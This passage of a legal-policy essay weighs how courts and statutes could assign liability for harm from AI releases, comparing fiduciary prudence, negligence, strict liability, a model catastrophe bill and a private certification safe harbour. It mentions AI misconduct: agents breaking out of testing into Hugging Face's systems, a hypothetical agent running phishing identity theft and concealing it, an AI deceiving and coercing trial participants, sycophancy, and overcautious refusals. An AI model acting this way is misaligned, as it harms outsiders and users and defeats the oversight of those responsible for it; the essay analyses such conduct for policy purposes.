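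Marks thinks courts can begin recognising these duties now, while Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to create them. They doubt that judges will recognise the duties under agency law, because it requires the person being represented to control the agent directly. Marks relies on a broader tradition in which courts infer a fiduciary relationship from the facts of a case, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill that would forbid agents to benefit their provider to the user's detriment, but it was still a discussion draft in August.

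Balkin's later work relies less on fiduciary law. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should hold the people and companies behind AI programs to objective standards, since the programs have no intentions for a court to examine. They would require a fiduciary's level of care only when the AI does a fiduciary's job. For instance, a bank that replaced a human adviser with a program would owe its clients the same care as before. For harms such as defamation, they compare the model to a badly designed product and would require reasonable care in choosing its training data, testing it and updating it.

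Ayres and Balkin call the fiduciary standard the highest level of care. That describes the duty of loyalty better than the duty of prudence, since the drafters of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act compared a prudent trustee to the reasonable person of tort law.

These proposals do little to support a bar on hindsight for AI. They are meant to add duties, so a developer would owe its users loyalty without necessarily gaining any protection in return. Most of the duties are also owed only to users, so they would not help a stranger harmed by the AI. A perfectly loyal agent might even help its user cheat someone else. Balkin has proposed a separate concept, "algorithmic nuisance", which treats the harm algorithms do to the wider public somewhat like pollution.

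### OpenAI's duty to humanity

OpenAI, a leading developer, has claimed a fiduciary duty that would cover strangers too. Its charter, first published in 2018, states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It also promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the company's aims in April 2026 without mentioning a fiduciary duty, though the charter was still on the company's website that June.

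The promise in OpenAI's charter is much weaker than a trustee's duty. Beneficiaries can sue a trustee, who cannot rewrite the trust at will, whereas OpenAI chose its own wording and can change it. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and had removed every reference to safety from the 2025 version. A duty to humanity could also weaken an injured person's claim, because the developer could argue that the release was good for humanity as a whole.

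The closest thing in trust law is a charitable trust, which serves a public purpose rather than named people. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who gave it $38 million in its early years, sued the company for breaching such a trust by pursuing profit. According to Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that Musk gave the money without conditions and "does not have a charitable trust to enforce". Musk lost in May 2026 because he sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether a trust existed.

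OpenAI's structure still leaves room for conflicts of interest. Its nonprofit foundation controls the company but owns only 26 percent of it, slightly less than Microsoft does. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. These two are in a better position to put the charitable mission first, but the other nine can outvote them.

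### When a whole industry may be careless

Courts can compare a trustee with its peers because there are many trustees, most investment prices are public, and records go back decades. Ramakrishnan lists only five companies as examples of those that dominate frontier AI, and says they are developing new systems at "breakneck speed". A court that compared them with one another might learn more about the pressure to launch than about reasonable care.

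American negligence law has an answer in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 tugboat case. In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had forecast the bad weather, and the tugs could have taken shelter in time if they had received them, but neither had a working radio receiver. Their owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply receivers.

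Judge Learned Hand agreed that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care is required. *Catastrophic Liability* explains the decision by comparing the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo lost without one.

Hand also pointed out that some tugs did have radios, so there was no settled custom for the owner to rely on. He concluded that the companies that had thought them necessary "were right, and the others too slack". This second argument would be especially useful in an industry with so few leading companies. If one developer had tested its safeguards in long conversations in spring 2024, a court would have some evidence that its rivals could have done so too. But any developer that publishes a new precaution may raise the standard for the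 whole industry, which gives all of them a reason to keep their methods private.

The tugboat case supports blaming a company for ignoring an available precaution, but not for failing to invent one. The radios in that case were cheap and already worked, whereas a method for detecting a new kind of dangerous behaviour may still be unproven when a developer has to decide whether to release its model.

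Competition can make a whole industry careless even when every company sees the danger. Suppose two developers must each pay for all the harm their own models cause, and each can spend $20 million on another month of tests that would prevent $100 million of expected harm from its model. If one waits while the other launches, the one that waits loses $200 million in sales to its competitor.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
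|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | Loses $20 million | Loses $220 million |
| Developer skips the tests | Gains $100 million | Loses $100 million |

Each developer does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. So both skip them, and each loses $100 million instead of the $20 million it would have lost if both had tested.

A court that compared these two developers would find that they had taken equal care. If it used the Hand formula instead, it would have to decide whether the $200 million in lost sales counts as a cost of testing. The lost sales should not count, because they move from one company to the other. The costs are the $20 million and whatever the public loses by waiting a month.

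OpenAI's 2018 charter expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building highly capable AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, is more positive about competition, which it credits with driving progress and giving people choice, though it also calls for limits on superintelligence. Because OpenAI warned of a race in 2018, it would find it hard to use the race as an excuse for skipping tests.

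Courts can also look outside the industry for a standard. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that voluntary guidelines, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, may already influence what judges consider reasonable. It also recommends learning from aviation, where software makers must document their work throughout development and outside experts check it. AI developers could copy both practices, but they could not fully copy aviation's practice of tracing what a program does back to its written requirements, because they don't write a model's abilities by hand. A legislature could still close most of this gap by using negligence law's approach to common practice instead of trust law's.

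### The choice to wait

A trustee cannot avoid risk by doing nothing, because it must put the money somewhere. Putnam found danger in every supposedly safe investment, and the Act's drafters note that people thought long-term bonds ideal for trusts until inflation eroded their value. It would therefore be unfair to blame a trustee merely because its choice turned out worse than another.

A developer can choose not to release a finished model. It may lose money, but the model cannot then harm users. The July 2026 intrusions show, however, that a model can still harm outsiders during testing. Ayres and Balkin therefore want the law to cover companies' "choices to use AI in the first place", as well as how carefully they design and train it.

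Delaying a release can also be a mistake. In 2019 OpenAI initially held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it was worried about misuse. Altman now writes that "in retrospect that was a misplaced worry", although it led the company to its strategy of releasing systems gradually. His judgment relies on hindsight, and the lack of serious harm afterwards does not prove the delay was unreasonable in 2019, when people had much less experience with such models. A rule against using hindsight would protect cautious decisions like this one as well as bold ones.

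Developers could argue that present law makes them too cautious. A person hurt by a released model can sue, but a patient whom an unreleased model would have saved normally cannot. Barring courts from using hindsight might reduce that imbalance. But developers already have a strong reason to launch, because they earn nothing from an unreleased model. The fear of lawsuits may only offset the attraction of early sales. It is hard to tell whether the fear or the attraction is stronger, and the answer probably differs between a medical tool with modest profits and a popular chatbot.

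The comparison with a trustee works better for some updates than for launches. Suppose a chatbot already in use sometimes encourages self-harm, and its developer has a new version that does so much less often but might have other faults. The developer must choose between risks, as a trustee does, because people may be hurt whichever version it offers. A court should be slow to blame it for choosing the risk that looked smaller. If the existing model works well and the new one mainly adds abilities, the developer needs a better explanation for not waiting. A statute could require developers to record, before each release, why they rejected a delay or a limited trial.

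### Judge or jury

Trust law developed in the English courts of equity, where judges sat without juries, and a judge still decides most trust cases. American injury claims usually go to a jury, and an appeals court cannot easily check whether a verdict given without reasons was based on hindsight.

Musk's claim against OpenAI was about a charitable trust, and the nine jurors only advised the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that she accepted their verdict. If the Raines' negligence claim reaches a jury, however, the verdict will normally bind the judge.

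Trustees can also go to court before anything has gone wrong. A trustee who is unsure about a decision can often ask a judge for instructions, and a court may approve the trustee's accounts every few years, as in the Bank of New York case. Approval usually prevents beneficiaries from later challenging matters that the accounts disclosed. AI developers have no similar procedure, so a judge will normally first examine a release after someone has been hurt.

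This difference hardly matters in most of Europe, where judges decide injury claims without a jury. In the United States, a legislature could not easily remove it by leaving the question of prudence to a judge alone, because the Seventh Amendment protects the right to a jury in most federal lawsuits for damages and most states have similar guarantees.

It could instead require jurors to answer written questions before they decide whether the developer is liable. They might have to state what the developer knew on the day of the release, which precaution it should have taken, and what evidence from before that day supports their answer. An appeals court could review those answers much as it reviews a judge's reasons. Some jurors would probably make up their minds first and look for supporting evidence afterwards, although judges can do that too.

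## Would strict liability govern AI releases better?

Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for harm its model caused, however careful it had been. The jury would therefore not need written questions about what the developer knew on the day of the release, or a bar on using hindsight to judge fault. It would still have to decide whether the model caused the injury and how much the injury cost, but courts already use later evidence for both.

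### Dangerous even with care

American courts apply strict liability to a few activities they call abnormally dangerous or ultrahazardous. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives as examples rubble from a dynamite blast that hits a passer-by and a pet tiger that bites off a neighbour's hand. The blaster and the tiger's owner must pay even if they took reasonable precautions, because these activities are uncommon and remain very risky despite such care.

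Gabriel Weil wants the law to treat the development of the most advanced AI in the same way. Porcaro (2026) made a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Porcaro writes that, by the developers' own account, models are getting better at hacking and the guardrails will always be imperfect. If nobody can remove the remaining risk, courts don't need to study cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required.

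Courts might not apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to AI releases. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage, so it may not extend to financial loss or stolen data. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally refused to apply it to sellers of dangerous products such as guns, because the danger comes from how buyers use them. The Third Restatement also excludes any activity in common use, and more companies will soon be able to build models with dangerous abilities. A legislature could remove these obstacles by declaring such releases abnormally dangerous.

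### The questions courts don't ask

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) objects to negligence law mainly because courts ask too narrow a question. Weil imagines an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but generally not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver should have chosen a lighter car. Weil likewise expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety methods, but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all.

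His July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, applies the same criticism to failures that present science cannot predict or prevent. In words that Ramakrishnan quotes, "negligence doctrine has no purchase" on such failures, because no court can name a missing precaution.

The 2025 essay illustrates the gap with a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to steal people's identities with phishing emails, and it hides the theft so well that a careful user wouldn't notice. The victims would have to prove that some specific precaution by the developer would have prevented the theft, which may be impossible. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, to deal with such cases. The developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it, and if neither the user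 nor any company that had modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen the conduct.

Strict liability could also encourage developers to invent new precautions. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence law gives them a reason to adopt only established ones. Suppose a developer has adopted all of these, and its model still has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm to outsiders. Research costing $3 million would halve that chance and so prevent $5 million of expected harm. Under negligence law, the developer would not be liable for the harm either way, so it would gain nothing from the research. Under strict liability, the research would save it an expected $2 million after costs. A prudence standard has the same weakness as negligence law, because it requires only what a prudent developer would do with present knowledge.

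### A model bill for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a bill for state legislatures to copy. The bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, but would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

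The bill covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, though a state could choose a different figure. It exempts users, universities and businesses that build products on someone else's model. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves.

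Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by proving that it had tested the model carefully or arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. It could still dispute that its model caused the harm, that the harm reached the bill's threshold, or that its own contribution was closely enough connected to the harm to make it liable. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which summarizes the bill, defends this approach partly on the ground that victims cannot prove carelessness when only the companies have access to the evidence.

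The thresholds would produce odd results. Deaths count over any twelve months and across all of a developer's models, so 100 separate suicides could qualify as a catastrophe. With only 99, the families would have to rely on existing law, which the bill leaves in place. Whether careful testing could help a developer against one family's claim would therefore depend on how many other deaths its models had caused within twelve months.

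The bill also makes a developer that publishes a model's weights liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm during the next five years. The limit to foreseeable harm is understandable, because the developer cannot supervise what other people do with their copies. But after a catastrophe, a court would have to decide whether the developer could have foreseen it, and hindsight could distort that judgment as it does in a negligence case.

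### Can a court condemn the release itself?

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, and replies that the release itself can be the careless act. He relies on *Bolton v. Stone*, an English cricket case, and *Lance v. Wyeth*, a Pennsylvania drug case in which the court described duties ranging from giving a warning to taking the drug off the market.

Economists separate how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A truck driver who takes a long scenic route to the grocery store puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find the detour negligent. Strict liability would make the driver weigh the view against the danger. Ramakrishnan accepts this about driving, but argues that social norms permit a scenic drive and do not permit a company to release a dangerous system because its behaviour is hard to predict. Jurors told to decide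 what a reasonably careful company would have done are also unlikely to care about the economists' distinction.

The two cases establish that a court can ask whether a release was justified, but not that courts will often find one unjustified. Miss Stone, who was hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, lost her case because the chance of such an injury was so small. Under strict liability she would have won. Ramakrishnan also acknowledges that judges sometimes dismiss claims of this kind before a jury hears them, because the judges doubt their own competence or defer to social custom. If powerful models become as ordinary as cars, judges may become just as reluctant to question a release. Courts would then also be less likely to call AI development abnormally dangerous, so Weil's approach would depend on a statute.

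### Benefits that go to other people

A developer under strict liability pays for all the harm its model causes but receives only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. Few people would want the developer to pay for the theft, but a general rule of strict liability would require it. Strict liability may also lead a developer to make its model refuse questions about safe doses of a common medicine far too often, because the developer would have to pay whenever someone used an answer for self-harm.

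Suppose a model can find weaknesses in software. The developer earns $2 million from this ability, defenders use it to prevent $100 million of damage to other people, and criminals use it to cause $30 million of damage. The public is much better off with the ability. But under strict liability the developer would lose $28 million by offering it, and would probably turn it off. Under negligence law, a court could count the wider benefits and find that offering it was reasonable.

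Weil replies that people who do useful things should still pay for the harm they cause, and that governments can reward benefits to others through grants, tax credits and prizes. He argues that excusing AI developers from paying for harm is itself a poorly targeted subsidy. His 2025 essay compares such harm to pollution, which companies should pay for even when they are producing something useful, such as electricity. The economist Steven Shavell, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, agrees that strict liability combined with subsidies is the right answer in principle.

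Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could aim the subsidies precisely enough. The developer could take a general grant of $50 million and still turn the software tool off, so the grant would have to reward that particular ability. Officials would then have to do the same for countless other uses. This is a serious practical objection. A court that weighs outside benefits under negligence law must estimate them too, but only for one case at a time and after someone has sued.

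A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. The ability to send emails efficiently would be exempt, even though criminals can use it to spread malware. But finding flaws in computer code falls between the two, and Ramakrishnan argues that courts could draw the line only by weighing risks and benefits, as they already do under negligence law.

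### When the harm is larger than the company

Strict liability deters a developer by threatening to make it pay for harm, so it deters less when the harm would exceed the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of property damage. The other carries a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion, but would earn the developer considerably more if nothing went wrong.

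The expected damage is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one. Suppose the developer is worth $800 billion. Either catastrophe would bankrupt it, so under strict liability its own expected loss is 1 percent of $800 billion, or $8 billion, in both cases. It would choose the riskier release for an extra $1 billion of profit, even though doing so adds $40 billion of expected damage to other people.

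Under negligence law, a developer that chose the safer release might convince a jury that it had taken reasonable care. If the safer release gave the developer a 25 percent chance of escaping liability and the riskier one gave it no chance, choosing the safer one would cut its expected loss from $8 billion to $6 billion. That $2 billion saving would outweigh $1 billion of extra profit from the riskier release. But if the riskier release earned an extra $5 billion, the safer one would be more profitable only if it gave the developer more than a 62.5 percent chance of escaping liability.

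Ramakrishnan gives a second example, in which a developer with $5 billion of assets might cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three sets of safeguards. The last two columns of this table show the cost of the safeguards plus the expected losses.

| Safeguards | Their cost | Remaining risk | Total expected cost to society | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
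| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive safeguards, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic ones. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the advanced or comprehensive ones. The figures only partly support this. If a jury would certainly excuse a developer that had advanced safeguards, those safeguards would cost the developer $50 million in total, less than the $60 million for the basic ones. But the developer would not choose the comprehensive ones, because they would cost $200 million even if they guaranteed it would never pay damages.

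A jury that applied the Hand formula correctly would require the advanced safeguards too, because spending another $150 million would prevent $800 million of expected harm. The developer would then do best to install only the basic ones, as it would under strict liability. Negligence law therefore improves on strict liability here only if the jury demands less care than society needs.

Ramakrishnan also considers how companies make decisions. Under negligence law, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that better testing may protect the company in court. Under strict liability, the lawyers could argue only that testing makes a disaster less likely, so engineers and business staff might have more influence.

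### Charging for near misses

Weil would deal with insolvency by making developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. In Weil's 2024 example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and the drug injures 100 of them. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. It therefore awards that amount in punitive damages, or $20 million to each injured participant.

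The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money. But the award is the right size only if every equally risky use of AI leads to a lawsuit like this one. If only one in ten does, the developer can expect to pay $200 million for each $2 billion of risk, so the court would have to multiply the award by ten. If there are no near misses, nobody can sue, and Weil accepts that his proposal works badly in that case.

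In a comment on the forum post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also accepts that developers might learn to prevent the near misses without doing much about the catastrophe. He would therefore give most weight to near misses whose prevention would also make the catastrophe less likely.

Present law would make such awards difficult. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation, such as the 200 times in Weil's example. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules.

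The proposal would also bring hindsight back, because the jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe after seeing the system fail. Weil considers this an advantage, because the failure reveals something about the system. But knowing about the failure could also make a catastrophe look more likely than the evidence justifies. A jury that put the chance at 2 percent instead of 0.2 percent would award $20 billion.

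Compulsory insurance would depend less on juries. Weil suggests that legislatures require more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. An insurer would examine the model before release, and a developer could not release it without buying a policy or showing that it had enough capital of its own. No insurer is likely to promise $5 trillion, so strict insurance requirements would in effect forbid some releases. Weil admits that compulsory insurance is partly regulation. The Future of Life Institute's bill does not require insurance, even though it applies only to very large harms.

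Weil rejects the approach of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required nuclear power companies to buy insurance but limited their liability. The public in effect bears any loss above the limit. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should continue to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

### Hindsight and the search for unknown risks

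Courts can also combine the two approaches by asking whether a design was reasonable given what people have learned since the sale, as *Barker* allows. Ben-Shahar (1998), in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*, examined how this affects manufacturers, who must choose a design before anyone knows how harmful it will be. The main example is the asbestos litigation.

Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, places the 1998 article among studies finding that liability for products that seemed safe at launch can make it harder to get safer products onto the market and keep them there. Ben-Shahar also explains that judging a design in hindsight amounts to strict liability if the manufacturer could not have anticipated the defect, because the manufacturer could have done little to avoid blame.

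When a developer does suspect a danger, the combined approach can give a different result from either negligence or strict liability. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a weakness that would cause $300 million of harm, and a $20 million safeguard would reduce that harm to $200 million. The safeguard would prevent only $10 million of harm on average, so the developer would sensibly skip it under either negligence or strict liability. But if a jury judges the design in hindsight and the weakness proves real, it will see that $20 million could have prevented $100 million of harm, and will make the developer pay the full $300 million. Skipping the safeguard therefore gives the developer an expected loss of $30 million. Since the design would look reasonable even in hindsight with the safeguard, and the developer would then owe nothing, it would spend $20 million to prevent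 an average of $10 million of harm.

Strict liability can encourage research into unknown risks, because victims do not have to prove what the research would have found. In the earlier example, the developer would run the $1 million test if victims could always prove that the model had injured them. If they could prove this less than 40 percent of the time, skipping the test would still be cheaper. Strict liability also does not encourage research that could not have found the fault in time. Ramakrishnan warns that strict liability makes evidence of causation even more costly to the company, which could further discourage testing.

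In Ben-Shahar's 2005 model, everyone believes a product is safe at launch. The manufacturer later receives a first, private hint of danger, and can withdraw the product, pay for a study that will settle whether it is dangerous, or keep selling.

Suppose another year of a model's use is worth $20 million, and there is a 30 percent chance of a fault that would cause $100 million of harm during that year. The expected harm is $30 million, so without more information the developer should withdraw the model. A study would be worth up to $14 million, because it would have a 70 percent chance of saving a harmless model worth $20 million. If the chance of a fault were only 10 percent, the developer should keep the model running, and the study would be worth up to $8 million.

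Liability can upset this calculation because withdrawing a model looks like an admission of fault. It may attract claims from past users who would not otherwise have sued, including some whose injuries had another cause. Suppose these extra claims come to $40 million. If the developer keeps the model, with a 30 percent chance of a fault, it expects to pay $30 million in damages and earn $20 million, for a net cost of $10 million. Withdrawing costs $40 million, so it keeps the model. If all the damages doubled, keeping the model would cost $40 million and withdrawing it $80 million, making withdrawal even less attractive. A developer that is reluctant to act on bad news also has less reason to pay for a study that might produce it.

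This result requires many past users and an injury with other common causes. Ben-Shahar's example is the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004. Heart attacks are so common that few users who had one could tell whether the drug had caused it. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update after a few days, too soon for the withdrawal to attract many claims for past injuries. The result also assumes that a court cannot discover the private hint. If the court could, it might punish the delay, as it would punish a trustee who ignored a warning.

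Ben-Shahar finds that similar problems arise under negligence law, so his model is not a reason to prefer negligence. The proposed remedies would instead reduce the manufacturer's liability, for example through rules of evidence. A state could do this for AI by barring claimants from using the withdrawal of an AI model as proof that it was defective.

### Harms that suit each rule

Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses of AI and different types of harm need different rules. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) would choose among those rules by asking what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it.

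Weil's case is most convincing when an AI agent injures outsiders or damages their property in a way nobody wanted, and the developer can afford to pay. Weil points out that outsiders, unlike users, can't influence the developer by switching to a competitor. Making the developer pay would also discourage little of value, since the public gains nothing when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer by mistake.

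The two sides nearly agree about models that plainly malfunction, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. Ramakrishnan is open to a narrow form of strict product liability for such behaviour, because it strongly suggests carelessness anyway.

Negligence law is better suited to cases where an AI gives plausible but mistaken medical advice, or where criminals misuse its ordinary skills, such as coding, because strict liability could discourage developers from offering such help. Logue adds financial advice, where the remaining risk is that the whole market falls. Nobody can insure every client against that at once, and strict liability would require an AI adviser to guarantee results it cannot control. The drafters of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act refused to make trustees insurers for much the same reason.

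If a catastrophe costs more than the developer owns, negligence law gives the developer only a slightly better incentive to prevent it than strict liability does, and neither rule would fully compensate the victims. Compulsory insurance or government checks before release would do more. But many disasters above the model bill's $1 billion threshold would not bankrupt a large company. A developer worth $800 billion could pay for a $2 billion blackout, and strict liability would give it a strong reason to prevent one.

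## Can a statute make careful process a defence?

A developer that takes great care still can't know whether a jury will agree, years later, that it took enough. A legislature could give it more certainty with a safe harbour, a statutory rule that protects a party from some or all liability if it followed stated steps. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act lists what a trustee must consider, but it isn't a safe harbour, because a court still decides afterwards whether the trustee considered it properly.

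A legislature can set the steps itself or leave them to an agency, a private body or the developers. Someone also has to check that the developer followed them. If an auditor checks before the release, hindsight bias cannot affect the result, because no injury has happened yet. For example, an inspector who had to approve Duluth's drawbridge plan in the autumn would not have known about the flood.

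The statute must also specify the legal effect of compliance. Compliance can end the case, or it can create a rebuttable presumption, meaning the court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise. Claimants in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, so a presumption adds little unless the statute also requires stronger evidence or bars juries from inferring carelessness from a malfunction alone. The presumption could matter more under California's second test for design defects, where the developer has to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks.

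### Ball's private overseers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a safe harbour that developers could choose to join. A government commission would license private bodies with technical and legal expertise and independence from the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards, certify the developers that met them, and audit those developers annually.

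In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort for harm from other people's misuse of its models. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew the certificate because the developer broke the standards.

Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to write malware that empties thousands of bank accounts, and the victims sue the developer. Under Ball's proposal, the court would ask whether the developer held a valid certificate and whether it was at least grossly negligent. Ordinary carelessness would not make a developer with a valid certificate liable, so its protection would be closer to a Delaware company director's than to a trustee's.

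Ball wants the commission to license several private bodies to oversee developers, competing on cost and methods. The idea comes partly from a paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the developers the scheme would cover. Competition creates a danger that developers will all choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a lax body's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a body with careless clients.

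The certificate would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Ball prefers this to regulating individual models because developers change their models almost weekly. Certifying the company also suits a prudence review, in which each update is a new decision.

Ball limits the protection to misuse because of how the law treats other basic technologies. If someone commits fraud by telephone, the victims cannot sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer misuses electricity. Ball adds that foreseeability cannot limit a developer's liability in the usual way, because people use intelligence for everything, so almost any misuse of it is foreseeable. If nothing changes, judges and juries with no special expertise will write the first standards for AI, based on the facts of whichever cases reach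 them.

### What the certificate would leave out

Most of the AI cases discussed so far might fall outside this safe harbour. Ball would keep developers liable when a model escapes from its test environment and harms outsiders, so OpenAI would have had no protection for the intrusions of July 2026. OpenAI's sycophantic update flattered people who were using ChatGPT normally rather than misusing it. It is harder to say whether a suicidal teenager who asks a chatbot about methods is misusing it. Certified developers would have a strong motive to describe injuries as misuse. Courts would have to decide case by case, which would bring back some of the uncertainty the scheme is meant to remove.

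The people who would lose their claims are mostly strangers to the developer, such as the owners of the emptied bank accounts. They could still sue the criminal, but they would recover money only if he could be found and had some. Ball criticises tort law because only about half of the money it awards reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. That programme pays people without requiring them to prove carelessness, but Ball's scheme includes no compensation fund. A legislature could add one and make certified developers pay into it.

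The comparison with phone and power companies also has limits. Ball acknowledges that many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in the United States, so their protection came with public control. The private bodies are supposed to provide that control for AI, and the bargain is fair only if those bodies are strict.

The private bodies' strictness would depend on the threat of losing their licences, a penalty that Ball calls blunt. A commission might hesitate to revoke a licence if that would expose several leading companies to lawsuits at once. With so few frontier developers, a private body might also depend on one or two of them for most of its income. Its staff would probably come from the industry and might own shares in the companies they audit. Ball suggests making them sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and capping the proportion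 of staff with industry experience. Each rule would make it harder to hire people who understand the models.

Hindsight could also return through the commission's investigations of private bodies. The commission would be most likely to investigate a body after one of its clients had caused a disaster, and a careful developer could then lose its protection because of another company's bad luck. Ball does not settle whether the developer would also lose protection for releases it had already made. A certificate would offer little certainty if so, but if past releases stayed protected, the developer could move to another overseer and the threat of losing protection would be weak.

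The exception for gross negligence and recklessness would also send some cases back to a jury that knew about the harm. A demanding standard does not remove hindsight bias. In the railway experiment, most mock jurors who knew about the crash found recklessness.

Ball also offers weaker versions of the safe harbour. Full protection could apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above it, the developer would have only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. A legislature could instead apply the presumption to every claim, though Ball expects some developers would then not bother to join. The threshold would make a developer's protection depend on how much harm happened to follow, which a bar on hindsight is meant to avoid, but it would still allow claims from the largest disasters.

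### Trust law's old lists

A legislature that wants certainty may write the required steps into the statute. Trust law took a similar approach with its lists of approved investments. Trustees knew in advance what they could buy, and a court could check a purchase quickly.

The lists worked less well over time because they treated safety as a fixed quality of the asset. Even a government bond can lose much of its value to inflation. If prices rise by 5 percent a year, the $100,000 it repays after twenty years will buy only what about $38,000 bought at the start. The modern rule abolished the lists' categories.

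A list of approved safety tests would probably go out of date much faster. A legislature writing one in spring 2024 might well have required developers to check a model's answers to single questions about self-harm. If the Raines are right that GPT-4o passed such tests but did worse in longer conversations, the statute could have protected OpenAI for running the wrong test. Ball notes, for example, that several laws and proposals used features such as the amount of computation in training to identify the most powerful models. Many of these thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training.

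The history of trusts also suggests how developers might respond to more protection. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's 2007 article, *Did Reform of Prudent Trust Investment Laws Change Trust Portfolio Allocation?*, first reported that institutional trustees held more stock after their state adopted the prudent investor rule. Most states had already dropped their lists of permitted investments, but older case law still made trustees wary of shares. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff estimate that the reform explains roughly 10 to 30 percent of the increase in these trustees' stock holdings between 1986 and 1997. The rest had other causes, probably including the long rise in share prices.

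If developers respond to the law as trustees did, a safe harbour would lead to somewhat more or earlier releases, although competition and profit would still influence them more than the law. The trust reformers wanted trustees to hold more stock, and the beneficiaries stood to gain from the extra risk, but some of the people harmed by an earlier AI release would gain nothing from it.

Pension law offers a newer model, which prescribes steps for choosing investments without approving particular assets. In March 2026 the US Labor Department proposed a safe harbour for people who choose the investments offered in workplace retirement plans. They would have to consider an investment's performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, benchmark and complexity. Courts would presume that a fiduciary who had weighed these factors objectively and thoroughly had made a reasonable choice. The list should stay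 useful longer than a list of approved assets, because fiduciaries can apply the same factors to new kinds of investment.

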